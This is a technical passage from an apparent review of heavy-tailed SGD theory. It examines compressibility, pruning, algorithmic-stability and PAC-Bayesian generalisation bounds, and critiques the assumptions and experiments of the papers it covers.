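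Here $\epsilon_\kappa$ is a correction for not knowing in advance which weights pruning will keep, and it goes to zero as $\kappa$ does. The term $A$ grows like the norm of the weights raised to the power of the number of layers. The required margin also depends on this norm and on the pruning error.

The bound falls roughly like $\sqrt\kappa$ with more pruning, but it starts very high. Barsbey and colleagues' smallest fully connected network for MNIST has 14.2 million weights and was trained on $n=60{,}000$ images. Without $A$ and the training error, the bound is still about 8 when 99% of the weights are pruned, and it drops below 1 only when about one weight in 10,000 remains.

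Heavier tails also make $A$ larger, since they produce larger norms. Barsbey and colleagues give an explicit version of the bound without this effect, because they assume that the scale of the weights shrinks like $d^{-(1/2+1/\alpha)}$. With 14.2 million weights, this makes the scale more than ten times smaller at $\alpha=1.5$ than at $\alpha=1.9$. So the bound is lower for heavier tails partly because it assumes smaller weights when the tails are heavier. The explicit version holds with probability at least $1-3d^{-\alpha/(2l)}$, where $l$ is the number of layers of weights. For the MNIST network, with $l=5$ and $\alpha=1.5$, that is only about 75%.

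The guarantee applies to the pruned network, not to the original network, whose generalisation needed explaining. The appendix to Barsbey and colleagues' paper gives a bound for the original network, but its added term is at least $2\sqrt{d\log n/n}$, or about 102 in the MNIST example. Compressibility can reduce only the part that depends on the norm, so it cannot bring the total below this value.

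### Pruning experiments

Barsbey and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four and six hidden layers, each 2,048 neurons wide, and a convolutional network with eight convolutional layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks had 9 to 27 million weights. Training used a constant step size and a batch size of 50 or 100, and continued until training accuracy reached 100%. On MNIST, the ratio $\eta/b$ ranged from 0.00001 to 0.0064 for the convolutional network and from 0.00005 to 0.0114 for the four-layer network. They estimated $\alpha$ separately for each layer and averaged the results. Larger values of $\eta/b$ gave lower estimates.

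They then pruned each network once, without retraining, and compared its test accuracy with the accuracy before pruning. Networks with lower estimated $\alpha$ kept much more of their accuracy when the smallest weights or singular values were removed. Removing whole 3 × 3 kernels from the convolutional networks gave similar results, but removing neurons from the fully connected networks worked less well. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that the layers of the fully connected networks may be too narrow for the theory to apply.

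The measurements on single layers are less impressive. At a relative error of 0.1, or a loss of 1% of the squared norm, the plots show pruning ratios from 24% to 37% and tail indices from 1.5 to 1.93. Independent Gaussian weights with equal variance would allow a pruning ratio of about 26.5%, and a 2,048 × 2,048 layer of independent stable weights with $\alpha=1.5$ would allow about 96%. The layers with the lowest estimated tail indices are therefore probably not made of independent stable weights. The comparison is less clear near $\alpha=1.9$, where the stable model predicts a pruning ratio of only about a third.

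A mixture of Gaussian weights with different variances would explain the same trend. It lowers the estimated index and makes pruning easier, as the second row of the table shows, even though every moment of the mixture is finite. The experiments support a connection between large $\eta/b$, uneven weights and easy pruning, but they don't establish infinite variance.

The networks with the highest $\alpha$ had the worst test accuracy in every setting. The plotted test accuracies range from about 72% to 80% for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, 52% to 58% for the six-layer network on CIFAR-10, and 98.9% to 99.5% for the convolutional network on MNIST. Training accuracy was always 100%, so lower test accuracy also means a larger generalisation gap.

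Heavier tails did not always improve generalisation further. Raj, Barsbey and colleagues (2023) describe the relationship in these experiments as only partially monotonic, and develop a theory to explain it in *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (see "Stability bounds, where heavier tails help only up to a point"). The compressibility argument does not explain this reversal. The experiments also varied $\alpha$ by changing $\eta/b$, so they cannot separate the effect of the tails from other effects of the step size.

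### Adding the heavy tails deliberately

Wan, Barsbey and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks Trained with Heavy-Tailed SGD*, removed the assumption that SGD creates heavy tails by adding stable noise to the weights at every step. They proved compressibility for a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units, whose output is the average of the units' outputs. If $\theta_i$ contains the weights of unit $i$ and $F$ is the loss, the update is

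$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta N\,\nabla_{\theta_i}F+\sigma\eta^{1/\alpha}X_i,\qquad 1<\alpha<2,$$

with fresh, independent stable noise $X_i$ for each unit.

The proof has three steps. For small $\eta$, the updates stay close to a system of Lévy-driven SDEs, with an error of order $(\eta N)^{1/\alpha}$. Each unit responds only to the average over all units, so as $N$ grows, the influence of any single unit on the others vanishes and the units' weights approach independent copies of a single process, with an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. Finally, Wan and colleagues show that this process has infinite variance at any positive time, so the limit theorem from compressed sensing applies to the norms of the units. They also prove that Gaussian noise doesn't make the network compressible in this sense as the step size goes to zero.

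The loss $F$ can be an average over a finite dataset, and the theorem does not require a stationary distribution. It requires a step size $\eta\le N^{-\alpha/2-1}$, which is about $10^{-7}$ for 5,000 units and $\alpha=1.75$, so one unit of training time takes more than eight million steps. It also requires bounded, smooth units, which excludes the ReLU units used in the experiments.

Even then, the theorem does not guarantee that the pruned network makes similar predictions. Suppose the units are tanh functions, with outputs between −1 and 1 and an output of 0 when all their weights are zero. After pruning 99% of the units, the average output can be at most 0.01 in absolute value, whatever it was before. The relative error in the weights may be tiny because a few noisy units have enormous norms, even if the many ordinary units that pruning removes contributed most of the output. Experiments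 are therefore needed to determine whether the pruned network remains accurate.

Wan and colleagues stopped training at about 95% accuracy and then removed as many units as possible while keeping 90% of the squared norm. The table shows their averages over five runs for networks with one hidden layer. ECG5000 is a dataset of heartbeat recordings. For the noise, they added the same random number to all the incoming weights of a unit.

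| Dataset and number of units | Noise | Units pruned | Test accuracy before pruning | Test accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG5000, 10,000 | none | 11.4% | 94.3% | 93.5% |
| | $\alpha=1.9$ | 30.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| | $\alpha=1.75$ | 60.2% | 94.3% | 90.8% |
| MNIST, 5,000 | none | 10.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| | $\alpha=1.9$ | 23.8% | 95.4% | 94.9% |
| | $\alpha=1.75$ | 40.6% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
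| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | none | 11.6% | 56.7% | 56.3% |
| | $\alpha=1.9$ | 30.3% | 52.6% | 52.7% |
| | $\alpha=1.75$ | 49.7% | 51.6% | 51.5% |

Without noise, the networks are barely more compressible by this measure than networks whose units all have equal norms, which would already allow 10% pruning. Noise increases the pruning ratio several-fold. On ECG5000 and MNIST, most of the loss in accuracy at $\alpha=1.75$ comes from pruning, while on CIFAR-10 the noise itself lowers accuracy by about five percentage points and pruning lowers it very little further.

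The CIFAR-10 results are also evidence against the link from compressibility to generalisation. The gap between training and test accuracy was 39.8 points without noise and 44.0 points at $\alpha=1.75$, where the networks were more compressible. Making weights heavy-tailed is therefore not enough to reduce the gap. The results are consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit and depends on the norm as well as on $\kappa$.

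Wan and colleagues also pruned by fixed amounts, a fairer comparison because every network loses the same share of its units. Networks trained with noise kept more of their accuracy on CIFAR-10 than those trained without it. The same was true for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a network with four hidden layers on CIFAR-100. But the main comparisons do not include Gaussian noise of similar size, so they do not separate the effect of heavy tails from that of training with noise in general.

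### Large learning rates in recent work

Later experiments confirmed that higher learning rates also make larger models easier to prune, until training diverges or accuracy falls sharply. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks including a ResNet18 on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and a Swin Transformer (a vision model) on photographs of faces. They removed between 10% and 90% of the neurons or filters and added up the shares of test accuracy that remained at each level.

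The same networks relied less on spurious correlations, such as identifying a bird by its background. Barsbey and colleagues propose a mechanism for this effect that does not involve power laws. A high learning rate makes the weights and output scores grow quickly, so the network makes confident mistakes on examples that contradict the spurious pattern. Those mistakes dominate the loss and push the network towards better features. Barsbey and colleagues do cite the heavy-tail theory as one plausible mechanism for compressibility.

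Quantisation, another form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that in language models, with all other settings fixed, the learning rate determines how well performance survives quantisation. Averaging several saved versions of a model also helps. Both effects coincide with flatter minima. Heavy tails would not easily explain this robustness, because a few very large weights widen the range that simple rounding must cover and leave less precision for the others.

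## Stability bounds, where heavier tails help only up to a point

Barsbey and colleagues found in their experiments that heavier tails were associated with better generalisation over only part of the range. Raj and colleagues explain this with algorithmic stability, which measures how much a trained model changes when one training point is replaced. Their bound requires α-stable noise, which they add to gradient descent themselves, but it doesn't need a fractal dimension, an information term or an assumption about compressible weights.

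### From stability to the generalisation gap

Let $A(S)$ be the random parameters that an algorithm produces from a dataset $S$. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $\varepsilon$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S'),z)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

for every data point $z$ and every two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one point. The average is over the algorithm's random choices. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer, who introduced this version of the definition, proved that the expected generalisation gap is then at most $\varepsilon$.

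The proof swaps a training point for a new one. Draw a dataset $S$ and a fresh point $z'$, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the dataset with $z_i$ replaced by $z'$. The average loss of $A(S)$ on $z'$ is the population loss. The average loss of $A(S^{(i)})$ on $z'$ is a training loss, because $z'$ belongs to $S^{(i)}$. All the points come from the same distribution, so this average equals that of $A(S)$ on $z_i$. Therefore

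$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(A(S))-\hat L_S(A(S))\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S),z')-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z')\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

The definition compares the distributions of $A(S)$ and $A(S')$, so two individual runs may end far apart without violating it. Noise can even improve stability by hiding the effect of a single point. But the theorem then bounds only the average generalisation gap over datasets and runs.

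### Least squares with one parameter

Take the one-parameter regression from earlier, with inputs $a_i$ and targets $y_i$, but with a fixed dataset of $n$ points. Let $v=\frac1n\sum_i a_i^2$ be the mean squared input. Raj and colleagues model SGD by gradient descent in continuous time with α-stable noise of scale 1, where $1<\alpha<2$:

$$dW_t=-\Big(vW_t-\frac1n\sum_i a_iy_i\Big)dt+dL_t^\alpha.$$

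Over time $t$, the gradient shrinks the effect of each random kick to $e^{-vt}$ of its original size. For α-stable noise, the scales add once raised to the power $\alpha$, so the total effect of the kicks has a scale whose $\alpha$-th power is $\int_0^\infty e^{-\alpha vt}\,dt=1/(\alpha v)$. The stationary distribution is therefore α-stable with scale $(\alpha v)^{-1/\alpha}$, centred at the least-squares solution.

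The variance of $w$ is infinite, so the expected squared loss is infinite on both the training set and new data, and no stability bound for it is possible. Raj and colleagues instead measure generalisation with the surrogate loss $|aw-y|^p$, where $1\le p<\alpha$. At $p=1$ this is the absolute error. The model still uses the gradient of the squared loss.

They then set every target to zero, arguing that other targets would only add terms that do not depend on $\alpha$. This is true of an upper bound at $p=1$, but not of the gap itself, because noise can mask a shift in the least-squares solution to a degree that depends on $\alpha$. With zero targets, the least-squares solution is 0 for every dataset, so there is nothing to overfit. As in the earlier case of an exact fit, ordinary SGD with a suitable step size would converge to 0 and have no gap. The inserted noise therefore causes the entire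 gap in the model, so the theorem cannot show that noise helps, only how different kinds of noise compare.

For $p=1$ one can find the stability constant directly. The mean absolute value of a symmetric stable variable with scale 1 is $\frac2\pi\Gamma(1-\frac1\alpha)$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}|aW|=|a|\,\frac2\pi\,\Gamma\Big(1-\frac1\alpha\Big)(\alpha v)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

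If no input exceeds $R$ in size, replacing one point changes $v$ by at most $R^2/n$. Differentiating with respect to $v$ gives the resulting change in the expected loss. The same calculation for general $p$ gives the bound of Raj and colleagues,

$$c(\alpha)=\frac{2R^{p+2}}{\pi vn}\,\Gamma(p+1)\cos\Big(\frac{(p-1)\pi}{2}\Big)\,\frac1\alpha\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha v}\Big)^{p/\alpha}\Gamma\Big(1-\frac p\alpha\Big),$$

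where $v$ now stands for a lower limit on the mean squared input of the datasets. The bound shrinks like $1/n$. As $p$ approaches $\alpha$, the last factor goes to infinity.

### The Fourier argument and the lower bound

With several parameters, the stationary distribution has no simple formula, but its characteristic function does. If $H=\frac1n\sum_i a_ia_i^\top$, then

$$\varphi(u)=\mathbb{E}\,e^{iu^\top W}=\exp\Big(-\int_0^\infty\|e^{-tH}u\|^\alpha\,dt\Big).$$

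Raj and colleagues therefore compare the two datasets through their characteristic functions $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$. For a loss $g$ with Fourier transform $\hat g$, the difference in expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{(2\pi)^d}\int\big(\varphi(u)-\varphi'(u)\big)\,\hat g(u)\,du.$$

In one dimension, the Fourier transform of $|aw|^p$ is proportional to $|u|^{-(p+1)}$, and $\varphi-\varphi'$ is of order $|u|^\alpha/n$ near zero. The integrand therefore behaves like $|u|^{\alpha-p-1}$ near zero, and the integral is finite exactly when $p<\alpha$. Convergence depends on the tail index because small values of $u$ correspond to the far tail of $W$.

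The result for $d$ parameters has nearly the same form, except that the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ replaces $v$ and $1/\alpha^2$ replaces $1/\alpha$. The result also holds for discrete steps if the step size is small enough.

Raj and colleagues add a lower bound for a particular distribution of inputs. It contains the same factor $\frac1\alpha\,\alpha^{-p/\alpha}\,\Gamma(1-p/\alpha)$ as the upper bound, but has $R^2$ in place of $v$. The two bounds therefore don't depend on $\alpha$ in quite the same way, because $(R^2/v)^{p/\alpha}$ also varies with $\alpha$.

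For one parameter and $p=1$, the average gap itself settles the question. The training loss is $\mathbb{E}|W|$ times the average of $|a_i|$ over the dataset. Datasets with larger inputs have a larger $v$ and so a smaller $\mathbb{E}|W|$, which makes the training loss slightly lower on average than the population loss. To leading order in $1/n$, the gap is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(|a|,a^2)}{vn}\cdot\frac1\alpha\,(\alpha v)^{-1/\alpha}\,\Gamma\Big(1-\frac1\alpha\Big).$$

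This has the same dependence on $\alpha$ as $c(\alpha)$, so in this example the gap varies with the tails in the same way as the bound. But the gap is small. For inputs spread evenly between $-h$ and $h$, it is $1/(2\alpha n)$ of the loss, or about 0.03% at $\alpha=1.5$ and $n=1{,}000$.

### How much variance heavier tails need

Two factors in $c(\alpha)$ pull in opposite directions. As the tails get heavier, $\Gamma(1-p/\alpha)$ grows because rare values contribute more to the average. But if $v$ is large, the scale $(\alpha v)^{-1/\alpha}$ shrinks. Raj and colleagues prove that $c(\alpha)$ increases with $\alpha$ everywhere from $\alpha_0$ to 2, so that heavier tails help, if

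$$v\ge\exp\Big(1+\frac2p-\log\alpha_0-\psi\Big(1-\frac p{\alpha_0}\Big)\Big),$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\log\Gamma$.

At $p=1$, this condition requires a data variance of about 307 to cover $\alpha$ from 1.5 to 2, and about 108 to cover 1.8 to 2. It is somewhat stricter than necessary. Setting the derivative of $c(\alpha)$ to zero gives the exact turning point, and shows that a variance of 186 is enough to cover $\alpha$ from 1.5 to 2. Below a variance of about 72 there is no turning point, and the bound is lowest for Gaussian noise. The table gives the turning point and compares $c(\alpha)$ with its Gaussian value, all at $p=1$.

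| Mean squared input $v$ | Turning point | $c(1.5)/c(2)$ | $c(1.2)/c(2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2.17 | 6.4 |
| 10 | none | 1.48 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.72 | 1.01 | 1.37 |
| 307 | 1.40 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1.28 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Practitioners commonly rescale their inputs to a variance of about 1, and in that case noise with $\alpha=1.5$ more than doubles the bound.

Heavier tails help when inputs are large because of how stable noise accumulates. Over a time $t$, the noise has scale $t^{1/\alpha}$, which is smaller for heavier tails when $t<1$. The gradient erases noise after a time of about $1/v$, so when $v$ is large, only noise accumulated over such a short time matters.

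The threshold therefore depends on the unit of time. In the SDE that Şimşekli and colleagues derived from SGD, one unit of time covers $1/\eta$ steps, and the noise has strength $\eta^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\sigma$ instead of 1. Using this strength in the model multiplies $c(\alpha)$ by $\sigma^p\eta^{p(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$, which changes the dependence on $\alpha$ in the same way as replacing $v$ with $\eta v$ inside the power $(1/\alpha v)^{p/\alpha}$. Heavier tails can then help only if $\eta v$ is above 72, but gradient descent on this loss diverges when $\eta v$ exceeds 2. Comparing gradient noise of equal scale seems to me fairer for SGD, and in that comparison heavier tails make this bound worse at every usable step size.

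### The V-shaped experiments

Raj and colleagues tested the theory by simulation. They drew inputs from a uniform distribution, set the targets to zero and ran

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta Hw+0.1\,\eta^{1/\alpha}\xi$$

for 3,000 steps, with $\eta=0.1$ and a fresh stable vector $\xi$ at each step. They used $n=1{,}000$ training points, 100 or 250 parameters and the absolute loss, and repeated every setting 200 times. To measure the gap, they compared the loss on the training points with the loss on a population of 100,000.

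For widely spread inputs, the median gap fell and then rose as the tails got heavier. The gap varied a lot between repetitions, which Raj and colleagues attribute to the heavy-tailed noise.

The V does not confirm the theorem, as they claim it does, because the theorem's condition cannot have held in the simulation. With several parameters and $p=1$, the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ must be at least about 2,270 to guarantee that heavier tails help from $\alpha=2$ down to 1.5. Below about 520, the bound gets worse with heavier tails at every $\alpha$. At a step size of 0.1, the simulation diverges if any eigenvalue exceeds 20.

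The falling side of the V may come from how the simulation scales its noise. The factor $\eta^{1/\alpha}$ is 0.32 at $\alpha=2$ but only 0.15 at $\alpha=1.2$, so runs with heavier tails had noise of a smaller scale. Medians are also largely unaffected by the rare, enormous values that raise the average loss in the theorem.

The second set of experiments used ordinary SGD without added noise. Raj and colleagues followed the design of Barsbey and colleagues' experiments and added CIFAR-100 to MNIST and CIFAR-10.

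Again, the networks with the highest estimated $\alpha$ had the worst test accuracy in every setting, and accuracy improved as $\alpha$ fell, up to a point. But here too $\alpha$ varied only because $\eta/b$ did. A learning rate can be too high for reasons unrelated to tails, and an optimum at an intermediate learning rate would produce the same V-shaped pattern.

### Losses that are not quadratic

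*Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed SGD with General Loss Functions* extends the approach to losses that need not be quadratic or convex. Its main assumption is dissipativity, which requires positive constants $m$ and $K$ such that

$$\langle\nabla f(w,z)-\nabla f(w',z),\,w-w'\rangle\ge m\|w-w'\|^2-K.$$

When $w$ and $w'$ are far apart, gradient descent pulls them together, as it would on a convex loss. Within a distance of $\sqrt{K/m}$, the loss can have several minima. The theorem also requires the loss to be three times differentiable in $w$, with bounded second and third derivatives, and its gradient to change only gradually with the data point.

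These assumptions exclude most neural networks. They imply that two points with zero gradient are at most $\sqrt{K/m}$ apart, but rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can move a minimum arbitrarily far. Weight decay would prevent this, but the gradient of a network with several layers can still grow faster than its parameters, which violates the bound on second derivatives.

The proof compares two SDEs, one for each dataset, driven by the same stable noise. If the surrogate loss has Lipschitz constant $\mathcal L$, the expected losses differ by at most $\mathcal L$ times the Wasserstein distance between the two parameter distributions, so it is enough to bound that distance. A similar bound for the squared loss would require the Wasserstein distance of order 2, which is infinite even for one-parameter least squares when $\alpha<2$.

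The proof divides time into short intervals and switches from one dataset to the other in one interval at a time. If data points are at most $D$ apart, replacing one of them changes the average gradient by at most

$$\frac{D}{n}K_2\,(2\|w\|+1),$$

where $K_2$ measures how sensitive the gradient is to the data. Each switch therefore causes only a small difference, and dissipativity makes that difference decay exponentially afterwards. Adding up all the intervals gives a finite total however long training lasts:

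$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\big|\le\frac{\mathcal LD}{n}\,K_2\,(2C_0+1)\,e^{G}\Big(\frac{C_1e^{\lambda}}{\lambda}+1\Big).$$

Here $G$ bounds the second derivatives of the loss, $C_1$ and $\lambda$ describe the exponential decay, and $C_0$ bounds the average length of the parameter vector. The rate is again $1/n$, but the constant can be very large. Once $G$ exceeds about 11, $e^G$ alone is larger than 50,000, which cancels the $1/n$ factor for 50,000 training points.

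### Where the second turning point comes from

The tail index enters this bound only through $C_0$. For $d$ parameters, the relevant part of $C_0$ is proportional to

$$g(\alpha;d)=\frac{2^\alpha\,\Gamma\big(\frac{d+\alpha}2\big)}{|\Gamma(-\frac\alpha2)|}\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{2-\alpha}+\frac1{\alpha-1}\right).$$

The last term goes to infinity as $\alpha$ falls to 1, where the noise no longer has a mean. A proposition in the preprint of *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed SGD with General Loss Functions* states that, for large enough $d$, $g$ increases with $\alpha$ from $\alpha_0$ to 2, where $\alpha_0$ is about 0.92 by the preprint's definition. The proposition cannot be right, because this range includes $\alpha = 1$, where $g$ is infinite.

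The published version repeats the definition, but its proof uses a different $\alpha_0$, which can be any number between 1 and 2. The proof shows that $g$ increases on the interval from $\alpha_0$ to 2 if $d$ is at least 2 and at least $1/\big((\log2)^2(\alpha_0-1)^4\big)$. This requires at least 34 parameters for $\alpha_0=1.5$ and about 21,000 for $\alpha_0=1.1$.

The turning point, found by minimising $g$ numerically, is about 1.61 for two parameters, 1.13 for a hundred and 1.01 for a million. For a large network, the bound therefore improves with heavier tails over almost the whole range.

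That improvement comes from a loose estimate, as the loss $\frac12\|w\|^2$ shows. This loss satisfies the dissipativity condition with $m=1$ and $K=0$, and we can calculate the average length of its stationary parameter vector exactly. The table compares this length with the part of $C_0$ that depends on $\alpha$, for a million parameters.

| Tail index $\alpha$ | Part of $C_0$ that depends on $\alpha$ | True average length of $w$ |
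|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 88,000,000 | 1,600 |
| 1.2 | 8,200,000 | 3,800 |
| 1.01 | 1,900,000 | 79,000 |

As $\alpha$ falls from 2 to 1.01, the estimate $C_0$ falls by a factor of about 2,000, while the true length it is supposed to limit rises by a factor of about 80. The estimate grows with dimension like $d^{(1+\alpha)/2}$, but the true length grows like $\sqrt d$ at every $\alpha$. If the true length replaced $C_0$, the bound for this loss would get worse as the tails got heavier.

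For discrete steps, the bound has an extra term of order $\eta^{2/\alpha-1}$, which does not shrink as the dataset grows. Ignoring constants, reducing this term to $1/50{,}000$ at $\alpha=1.5$ requires a step size of about $10^{-14}$. As $\alpha$ approaches 2, the exponent goes to zero, so a smaller step size hardly reduces the term. The term shrinks with heavier tails only because the estimate of the discretisation error becomes poor near the Gaussian case.

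### Noise that does not depend on the data

Both stability papers use a finite dataset, so they address the generalisation gap that arises in real training. But the stable noise in their models does not depend on the dataset, so changing one training point changes the gradient but not the noise.

In offline SGD, the noise comes from the data. Replacing a training point changes the minibatch gradients that contain it, and therefore both the average gradient and the noise around it. A stability bound for SGD itself has to account for both changes, but these bounds account only for the change in the average gradient. SGD's noise also vanishes where the model fits the training data exactly, whereas the inserted noise has the same strength everywhere.

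The models also vary $\alpha$ while holding everything else fixed. In the theory of online least squares, the step size, the batch size and the data determine $\alpha$, and changing any of them also changes how fast SGD contracts and how widely its parameters spread. So even a correct curve of the generalisation gap against $\alpha$ would not predict the effect of raising the step size.

### Adding momentum

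SGD with momentum keeps a velocity $q$, which accumulates past gradients and moves the parameters. Dang, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, study the version

$$q\leftarrow q-\eta\gamma q-\eta\nabla\hat F(w)+\text{stable noise},\qquad w\leftarrow w+\eta q,$$

where $\gamma$ is the friction. More friction makes the velocity forget old gradients sooner.

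For the continuous-time limit, Dang and colleagues prove a $1/n$ bound on the expected gap, again with a Lipschitz surrogate loss and under a dissipativity condition similar to the earlier one. Some of the bound's constants are not explicit, so they cannot use it to compare momentum with plain SGD. They make that comparison for quadratic losses with zero targets, where the two bounds have the same form, except that the SGD bound contains the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ and the momentum bound contains a number that is never larger than that eigenvalue. The momentum bound is therefore at least as large as the SGD bound, and they conclude that momentum can be harmful under heavy-tailed noise.

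A larger upper bound does not imply a larger gap, and these two bounds cannot be correct as stated. Both are proportional to the norm of the starting point, so for a run that starts at zero they imply that the two datasets have identical stationary distributions. Those distributions do not depend on the starting point, and they generally differ. The proof for momentum also uses a decay rate that is valid for symmetric matrices, but the momentum matrix is not symmetric. With one parameter, $v=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the smallest singular value would give decay like $e^{-0.95t}$, but the true decay is like $e^{-0.05t}$.

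In the Gaussian limit with one parameter, the stationary variance can be calculated exactly. If the noise has the same strength in both SDEs, the variance under momentum with friction $\gamma$ is $1/\gamma$ times the variance under plain SGD. To leading order, the average gap in absolute loss is then $1/\sqrt\gamma$ times as large, so momentum reduces the gap if $\gamma$ is above 1 and increases it if $\gamma$ is below 1. The gap in this example grows without limit as the friction goes to zero, whereas Dang and colleagues infer from their bound that less friction is better.

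Their experiments nevertheless favoured plain SGD. On synthetic regressions with 1,000 training points, 100 or 250 parameters and 250 random seeds, plain SGD had a smaller median gap than momentum with $\gamma=2.5$ or $\gamma=5$ in every setting. Plain SGD also had higher test accuracy than momentum for a fully connected and a convolutional network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and test accuracy fell with more friction. They trained these networks with added noise to 100% training accuracy, or slightly less in rare cases.

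The effective learning rate could explain this order. Under momentum, each gradient moves the parameters over many steps, by a total of $\eta/\gamma$ times its own length. At $\eta=0.05$, this factor is 0.02 for $\gamma=2.5$ and 0.01 for $\gamma=5$, compared with 0.05 for plain SGD. The methods therefore rank in the same order by accuracy as by effective learning rate. Testing the effect of momentum itself would require runs with the same effective learning rate and the same total displacement from noise.

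## The bound from the fractional Fokker–Planck equation

The stability bounds control only the average generalisation gap over datasets, and their constants can grow quickly with the number of parameters. Dupuis and Şimşekli list both as weaknesses in their March 2024 slides. Their own 2024 bound holds with high probability over the draw of the dataset and has no mutual-information term. They present it as the first computable high-probability bound for heavy-tailed SDEs, although it contains a length $R$ whose value is not given by the theory.

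### The price of moving away from a prior

The new bound is PAC-Bayesian, like the earlier one for whole training paths, but it compares distributions of the parameters at a single time. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior $\rho_S$, which training on the dataset $S$ produces, lies from the data-independent prior $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\rho_S}\Big[\log\frac{d\rho_S}{d\pi}(w)\Big].$$

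It is zero if training ignores the data and leaves the parameters distributed like the prior. Dupuis and Şimşekli prove that, for a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the dataset,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\rho_S}\big[L(w)-\hat L_S(w)\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\pi)+\log(3/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

The bound still applies to the gap averaged over the algorithm's random choices. For $n=60{,}000$, it is below 1 only if the divergence is less than about 60,000 nats, or 1.4 bits per data point, and below 0.1 only if the divergence is under 600 nats. A useful bound therefore requires a prior close to the distribution that training produces, and a limit on the divergence between the two.

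### How the distribution changes during training

The model is gradient descent on the training loss $\hat F$ with weight decay $\lambda$ and added stable noise:

$$dW_t=-\nabla\hat F(W_t)\,dt-\lambda W_t\,dt+\sigma_1\,dL_t^\alpha,\qquad 1<\alpha<2.$$

Individual paths of this process jump about, but the probability density $u_t$ of $W_t$ changes smoothly. It follows the fractional Fokker–Planck equation,

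$$\partial_tu_t=-\sigma_1^\alpha(-\Delta)^{\alpha/2}u_t+\nabla\!\cdot\!\big(u_t\,(\nabla\hat F+\lambda w)\big).$$

The last term moves probability downhill. The first term describes the jumps, using an operator known as the fractional Laplacian:

$$-(-\Delta)^{\alpha/2}u(w)=C_{\alpha,d}\int\frac{u(w+z)-u(w)}{\|z\|^{d+\alpha}}\,dz.$$

The density at $w$ rises as jumps arrive from other points and falls as jumps leave, and long jumps are rarer than short ones. Combining $z$ and $-z$ near zero ensures that the integral converges. At $\alpha=2$ the ordinary Laplacian replaces the integral, and probability spreads only between neighbouring points.

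For the prior, Dupuis and Şimşekli remove $\nabla\hat F$ from the SDE and take the stationary distribution of the remaining equation. This is a stable distribution centred at zero with scale $\sigma_1(\alpha\lambda)^{-1/\alpha}$, and it does not depend on the data.

They then differentiate the KL divergence with respect to time. With $v_t=u_t/\pi$, the ratio of the two densities, the result is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(u_t\|\pi)=-\sigma_1^\alpha B(v_t)-\int\nabla v_t\cdot\nabla\hat F\;\pi\,dw.$$

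The quantity $B$ is never negative, so the noise always pulls the distribution back towards the prior. Only the gradient of the training loss can push it away. Young's inequality splits this second effect into two parts. For any $C>0$, it is at most

$$\frac C2\,J+\frac1{2C}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\hat F(W_t)\|^2,\qquad J=\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\log v_t(W_t)\|^2.$$

The expected squared gradient can stay in the final bound, since one can estimate it during training. The Fisher information $J$ has to go. Brownian noise removes it exactly, because in that case the noise term is a multiple of $J$. With stable noise, $B$ is instead proportional to

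$$\int_0^\infty J(r)\,r^{1-\alpha}\,dr,$$

where $J(r)$ is a version of the Fisher information that compares $v_t$ at points up to a distance $r$ apart, and $J(0)=J$.

### Theorem 4.4 and the unknown length

Assumption 4.3 connects $J(r)$ to $J$ by requiring a length $R>0$ such that $J(r)\ge\frac12J(0)$ for every $r\le R$, at every time and for almost every dataset. For one time and one dataset, such an $R$ exists because $J(r)$ is continuous. The assumption is strong because the same $R$ must work for every time and almost every dataset. Dupuis and Şimşekli argue informally that $R$ can be large when the trained distribution is close to the prior, but they give no way to calculate it.

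Under this assumption, Theorem 4.4 states that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the average gap after training for time $T$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K_{\alpha,d}}{n\sigma_1^\alpha}\int_0^T\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\hat F(W_t)\|^2dt+\frac{\Lambda+\log(3/\gamma)}n},$$

$$K_{\alpha,d}=\frac{(2-\alpha)\,\Gamma(1-\frac\alpha2)\,d\,\Gamma(\frac d2)}{\alpha2^\alpha\,\Gamma(\frac{d+\alpha}2)\,R^{2-\alpha}}.$$

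Here $\Lambda$ is the divergence of the initial distribution from the prior. For small discrete steps of size $\eta$, an informal version of the proof replaces the integral with $\eta$ times the sum of the squared gradients. This version needs an assumption like 4.3 for a process that interpolates between the steps. Unlike the stability bound for discrete steps, the resulting bound has no separate error term that fails to shrink as $n$ grows.

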